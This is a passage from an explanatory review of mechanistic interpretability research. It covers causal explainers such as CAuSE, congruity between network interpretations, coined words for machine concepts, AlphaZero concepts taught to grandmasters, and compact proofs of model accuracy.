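Researchers can build a causal test into the training that produces an English explanation, rather than checking the explanation afterwards. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers that label a combination of image and text, for example by deciding whether a meme is offensive.

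The classifier has an encoder, which turns the image and text into a list of activations, and a final part, which turns those activations into a label. CAuSE passes the activations to GPT-2, which writes an explanation. Another network compresses GPT-2's output into a new list of activations, and a copy of the classifier's final part predicts a label from it. Training makes the sum of four terms as small as possible:

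Loss = L_text + L_label + L_swap + L_weights

- L_text is low when GPT-2 writes explanations like those in the training data.
- L_label is low when the copy gives the same labels as the classifier.
- L_swap is low when the copy and the classifier still agree after an interchange intervention on matching neurons, with a random 20% of neurons changed at each step.
- L_weights is low when the copy has the same weights as the original.

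To test the result, the researchers change the classifier's activations so that its label changes, and check whether the explainer's label changes too. They combine the score from this test with the share of cases in which the explainer names a usable label. With one of the classifiers on a dataset of memes, CAuSE scored 53 out of 100, compared with 18 for a version trained only on the text. CAuSE had the best combined score in 10 of 12 pairings of classifier and dataset.

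In one example, a classifier was asked whether a picture showed a storm and answered yes. CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white", whereas a person would have mentioned the dark clouds. If the explanation is true, the classifier relies on a shortcut, which could be tested by showing it the same scene in colour.

But the scores measure only whether the labels agree and don't test the stated reason. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the explainer as a whole is a causal abstraction of the classifier, but this proof doesn't extend to the English sentence. The copy receives a summary of GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary rather than the sentence itself. That summary could carry the label in a form unrelated to the sentence's meaning. GPT-2 also learned its reasons from texts that people or another language model wrote without access to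 the classifier's internals. Human raters found the explanations from CAuSE slightly more relevant to the classifier's answer than those produced after training only on text (2.49 compared with 2.29 out of 5) but less fluent.

### When are two interpretations equivalent?

Comparing explanations also requires a way to tell a real disagreement from a difference in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For the toy network, the table of sums and the four-rule causal model give the same answers but fail this test, because a network that has memorised every sum implements the table but not the rules. Calling the variable C "overflow" instead of "carry" does not affect equivalence.

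Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two networks' interpretations are equivalent by comparing the networks directly, without stating either interpretation. They create variants of each network by changing parts outside the circuit for the task, which they assume leaves the interpretation intact. They then test whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. They measure resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.

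Each round makes two such comparisons, one starting from each network. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a network's own variant is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If a network's own variant is closer in all 20, the congruity is 1 − |2 − 1| = 0, so the networks are easy to tell apart. If it is closer in 10, as expected by chance, the congruity is 1. If it is closer in 14, the congruity is 0.6.

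Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

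Earlier studies had found one circuit for indirect object identification in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. If this pattern holds, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. The researchers could not fully explain why a few pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores.

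They also prove limits on how far activations can stand in for interpretations. In simplified form, the lower limit is

D ≥ (d − e) / (L + 1)

where D is the distance between the interpretations and d the distance between the networks' activations. The error e allows for differences in the networks' outputs and for imperfect summaries of their activations. L measures how much a small change in a circuit can change those summaries. A large difference in activations is therefore evidence of different interpretations, unless e or L is also large.

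The reverse inference is weaker, especially for vague interpretations, because the upper limit on D grows with the variety of networks that each interpretation allows. The table of sums, for example, allows any network that gives the right answers, so similar activations are weak evidence that it matches another interpretation.

The definition also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that the differences between interpretations disappear if researchers allow any reversible map. Because the method doesn't specify an interpretation, it can suggest that two networks add in the same way without showing whether either network carries digits.

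### The languages side by side

The table treats attribution graphs separately because they combine a causal graph with English labels.

| Form of explanation | What it can express | How to refute a claim | What it omits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | The steps of an algorithm, for every input it covers | Swap a variable's value and find an output that the model doesn't predict | How the network carries out each step | Somebody has to think of the algorithm, then search for each variable |
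| Attribution graph | Which labelled features led to one output | Change the features in the original model and find a different effect | Error nodes, the reasons for attention, and other prompts | Training a transcoder once, then an hour or two of labelling, or under a dollar with a language model |
| English description of a neuron or feature | What activates a component, or what it does | Find texts or interventions that contradict the description | How components work together | Under a cent per feature in large batches |
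| English description of an activation | Anything that words can express about one moment in a text | Check it against the text, edit it and rebuild the activation, or use another method | The steps before and after that moment | Training two language models, then hundreds of tokens per activation |
| Knowledge base | The facts a model states, and rules that connect them | Ask the model again; for a claim about storage, change the supposed entry | The mechanism behind the answers | About $7,000 for 38 million triples |

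## Do human concepts fit what networks represent?

Causal models, English descriptions and knowledge bases all use words people already had. For example, researchers call a direction in the toy addition network "the carry" and a group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku "Texas". If a network divides up the world differently from people, such a name may fit only roughly. A familiar name can also make part of a network look better understood than it is.

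### What a label adds

Wentworth makes this last point about causal graphs in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. In one of Judea Pearl's graphs, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Replacing the variables' names with random strings would make the graph look harder to understand but wouldn't change any calculation, because the mathematics doesn't use the names. For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what a model's internal parts correspond to in the world, and labelling a node "tree" doesn't do this, so the node is no more interpretable than an unlabelled neuron.

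One reader replied that the number of parameters also matters. Five unlabelled parameters are easier to work out than 5,000, although a trillion may be as hopeless as a quadrillion.

The argument is also weaker for causal models whose inputs and outputs people can observe. If someone renames the toy network's carry "x7", a reader can still work out what it is, because the rules set it to 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9, and add ten to the answer when it is 1. In the sprinkler graph, by contrast, only the labels connect the variables to anything outside the graph.

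Researchers therefore need evidence beyond a neuron's name to show that it means "tree". They could check Geiger, Harding and Icard's three conditions: information, use and the possibility of error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe an intervention that tests the third. If a neuron in an image classifier means "tree", copying its activation from a photo of a tree into a run on a photo of an empty field should make the classifier more likely to report a tree.

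A neuron could meet all three conditions and still not mean "tree". Suppose it responds to branching shapes. Most large branching shapes in ordinary holiday photos are trees, so on those photos it would look like a tree detector. Photos of antlers would reveal the difference, but somebody would still have to decide whether responding to antlers is a mistake in detecting trees or a correct detection of branching shapes. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which part of a brain responds to objects that only look like faces. Calling this response a mistake requires an assumption about what the system is for.

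*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the third condition, partly because tying the criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Dropping it would not help us choose between "tree" and "branching shape", because the neuron meets the other two conditions under either label. Choosing between them requires inputs on which the labels make different predictions.

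### New words for machine concepts

Perhaps neither label is right, and the neuron responds to something for which people have no word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent words for such cases. Their premise is that people and machines form different concepts. Their example is a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They think a general idea lay behind the move, but nobody has worked out what it was.

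A new word would also guard against wishful thinking. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but they argue that such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat". Their case for new words is therefore mainly about convenience, which matters a great deal to people who discuss thousands of features.

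Their method adds a new token to a language model's vocabulary. The researchers train only the new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Each training prompt x contains the new word and comes with a preferred response y_c and a rejected one y_r. Training makes this average as small as possible:

average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

The loss L is low when the word makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves as before on prompts without the word.

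The researchers used one new word to request diverse responses, and tested it by having Google's Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds a given number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that it succeeded only about 20% of the time even after 100 tries. Adding the word made its guesses much more varied.

Another word stood for a good response, as measured by Gemma's scores for its own answers. Responses to requests for something "extremely good" in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and responses to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2. When the researchers asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one. This suggests that refusals are among the responses Gemma scores low, although the difference in average scores is small.

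Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a newer Gemma model what its new words meant. To check an answer, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured

share of the gap closed = (x − base) / (target − base)

where base is the model's usual behaviour, target is the behaviour in the training examples, and x is the behaviour with the new prompt. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Descriptions that a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers closed 83%, and Gemma's most common one-word synonyms closed 25%.

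Some synonyms made no sense to people, and the researchers call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual length and theirs. The word also reduced the median length of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A verbalizer's descriptions could have the same problem, because a second model might successfully use a word in a sense that no human reader would guess.

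This check shows whether a description causes the right behaviour, which is not quite the same as stating what the word means. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to write random strings and misspellings, and it closed 127% of the gap because the resulting answers were even worse than the training examples. Most of the concepts were human ones from the start, so the experiments are better evidence that people can teach models a new word than that people can learn a machine's concept. One word had a less familiar meaning: responses that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time with examples in the prompt, but a person can't learn from these results what the responses have in common.

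### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they matter to a network's calculations but people can't understand them even with good explanations. According to their principle of explanatory optimism, such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligent system in a certain class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The idea resembles the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. People may likewise need a lot of time, memory aids and other tools to understand a network.

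Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture on which interpretability depends, and they offer no argument that it is true. They leave the class of systems undefined, so nobody can test the strong form yet. The principle still allows that we may need new words, since people often learn a concept and its name together.

Some evidence supports the idea that different minds share concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) points out that people can understand one another's language and that neural networks seem to contain a lot of structure people can interpret. It also considers two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables, and proves conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's, which makes translation between them possible. The result still holds approximately if the conditions are only approximately met. The proof doesn't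 establish whether the important variables in real networks meet them.

The evidence from networks is also selective, because researchers most easily recognise the concepts they already have. Networks could also come to share concepts with one another that people don't have. The word "lack" is a small example, though both models came from Google. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people and do things that people don't yet know how to do.

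### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

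AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in activation space. They looked for the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + …

as small as possible while v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.) Keeping the sum small favours directions that involve few neurons.

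The researchers then removed concepts that seemed unteachable or familiar. To test teachability, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it chose the final version's moves more often in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed 27.1% of the rest, because activations from human games could represent them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

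Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
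| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one improved by only a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also have learned something about AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts, which the study can't rule out because no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions.

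The grandmasters' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In AlphaZero's solution to one puzzle, a bishop move provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's position, and the bishop then withdraws. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move but, after seeing the calculations, explained in ordinary chess terms why AlphaZero's was clever. The grandmaster's score for this concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. For another concept, improving one's position while behind in material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one.

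Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant, because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. If so, existing words may describe each move, even if nobody has a short name for the pattern that connects the moves. The grandmasters in the study learned from examples, so the patterns didn't need names.

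The results support optimism about some machine concepts. They are weak evidence of how common alien concepts are, because the researchers had already filtered out concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples. The Alignment Project, a research fund, lists as an open question how useful features and circuits are in superhuman systems, and suggests studying it in chess and biology models.

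### Proofs that need no human reader

An explanation can be useful even if nobody reads it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations into proofs that a network's average score is at least some number b. A program calculates b from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's result never exceeds the true average.

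For the toy addition network, the simplest proof is to run all 8,100 sums. If a researcher can show that the network processes the ones digits separately and passes only the carry to the tens, it is enough to check 262 cases: 100 pairs of ones digits and 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 combinations of tens digits and carry. The proof does not depend on what the parts are called.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy the numbers they attend to. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Three of them give the following averages:

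| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's paths and check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the researchers must assume that whatever they haven't explained behaves in the worst possible way. Mean ablation replaces the unexplained part with an average instead.

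Proof length and the tightness of the bound therefore measure understanding together. If two explanations lead to proofs of the same length, the one with the tighter bound captures more of what the network does. Some of the shorter proofs treat the attention pattern as a single direction, and they gave tighter bounds for networks where this was closer to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare rival accounts of networks that combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. The paper's own account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier accounts did.

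The method has not scaled to large models, because small unexplained errors add up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how this happens in a proof based on a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct many layers. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and tₗ is the new error it adds. With K = 2 and t = 0.1 in every layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. The real errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless somebody can show why they do.

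Crosscoders could also remove the need to devise a proof by hand for each model and task. So far, they give a meaningful bound for single MLP layers but not for a whole model, even one with only 33 million parameters. Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. A crosscoder trained with a penalty for this retained 63% of its full performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer was kept, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

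Researchers can also try to prove that an explanation holds for a whole range of similar texts. This is harder than testing it on a few, because small changes in wording can change which features are most active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) trained SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 with this goal and reduced the largest possible reconstruction error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. They think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording. They checked each layer separately because their tools can't yet handle a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that exact verification methods scale poorly to attention layers.

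A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network is supposed to do. The small transformers only had to return the largest number. A proof that a language model is honest would need an equally exact definition of the human concept of honesty, even if nothing in the network matches that concept.
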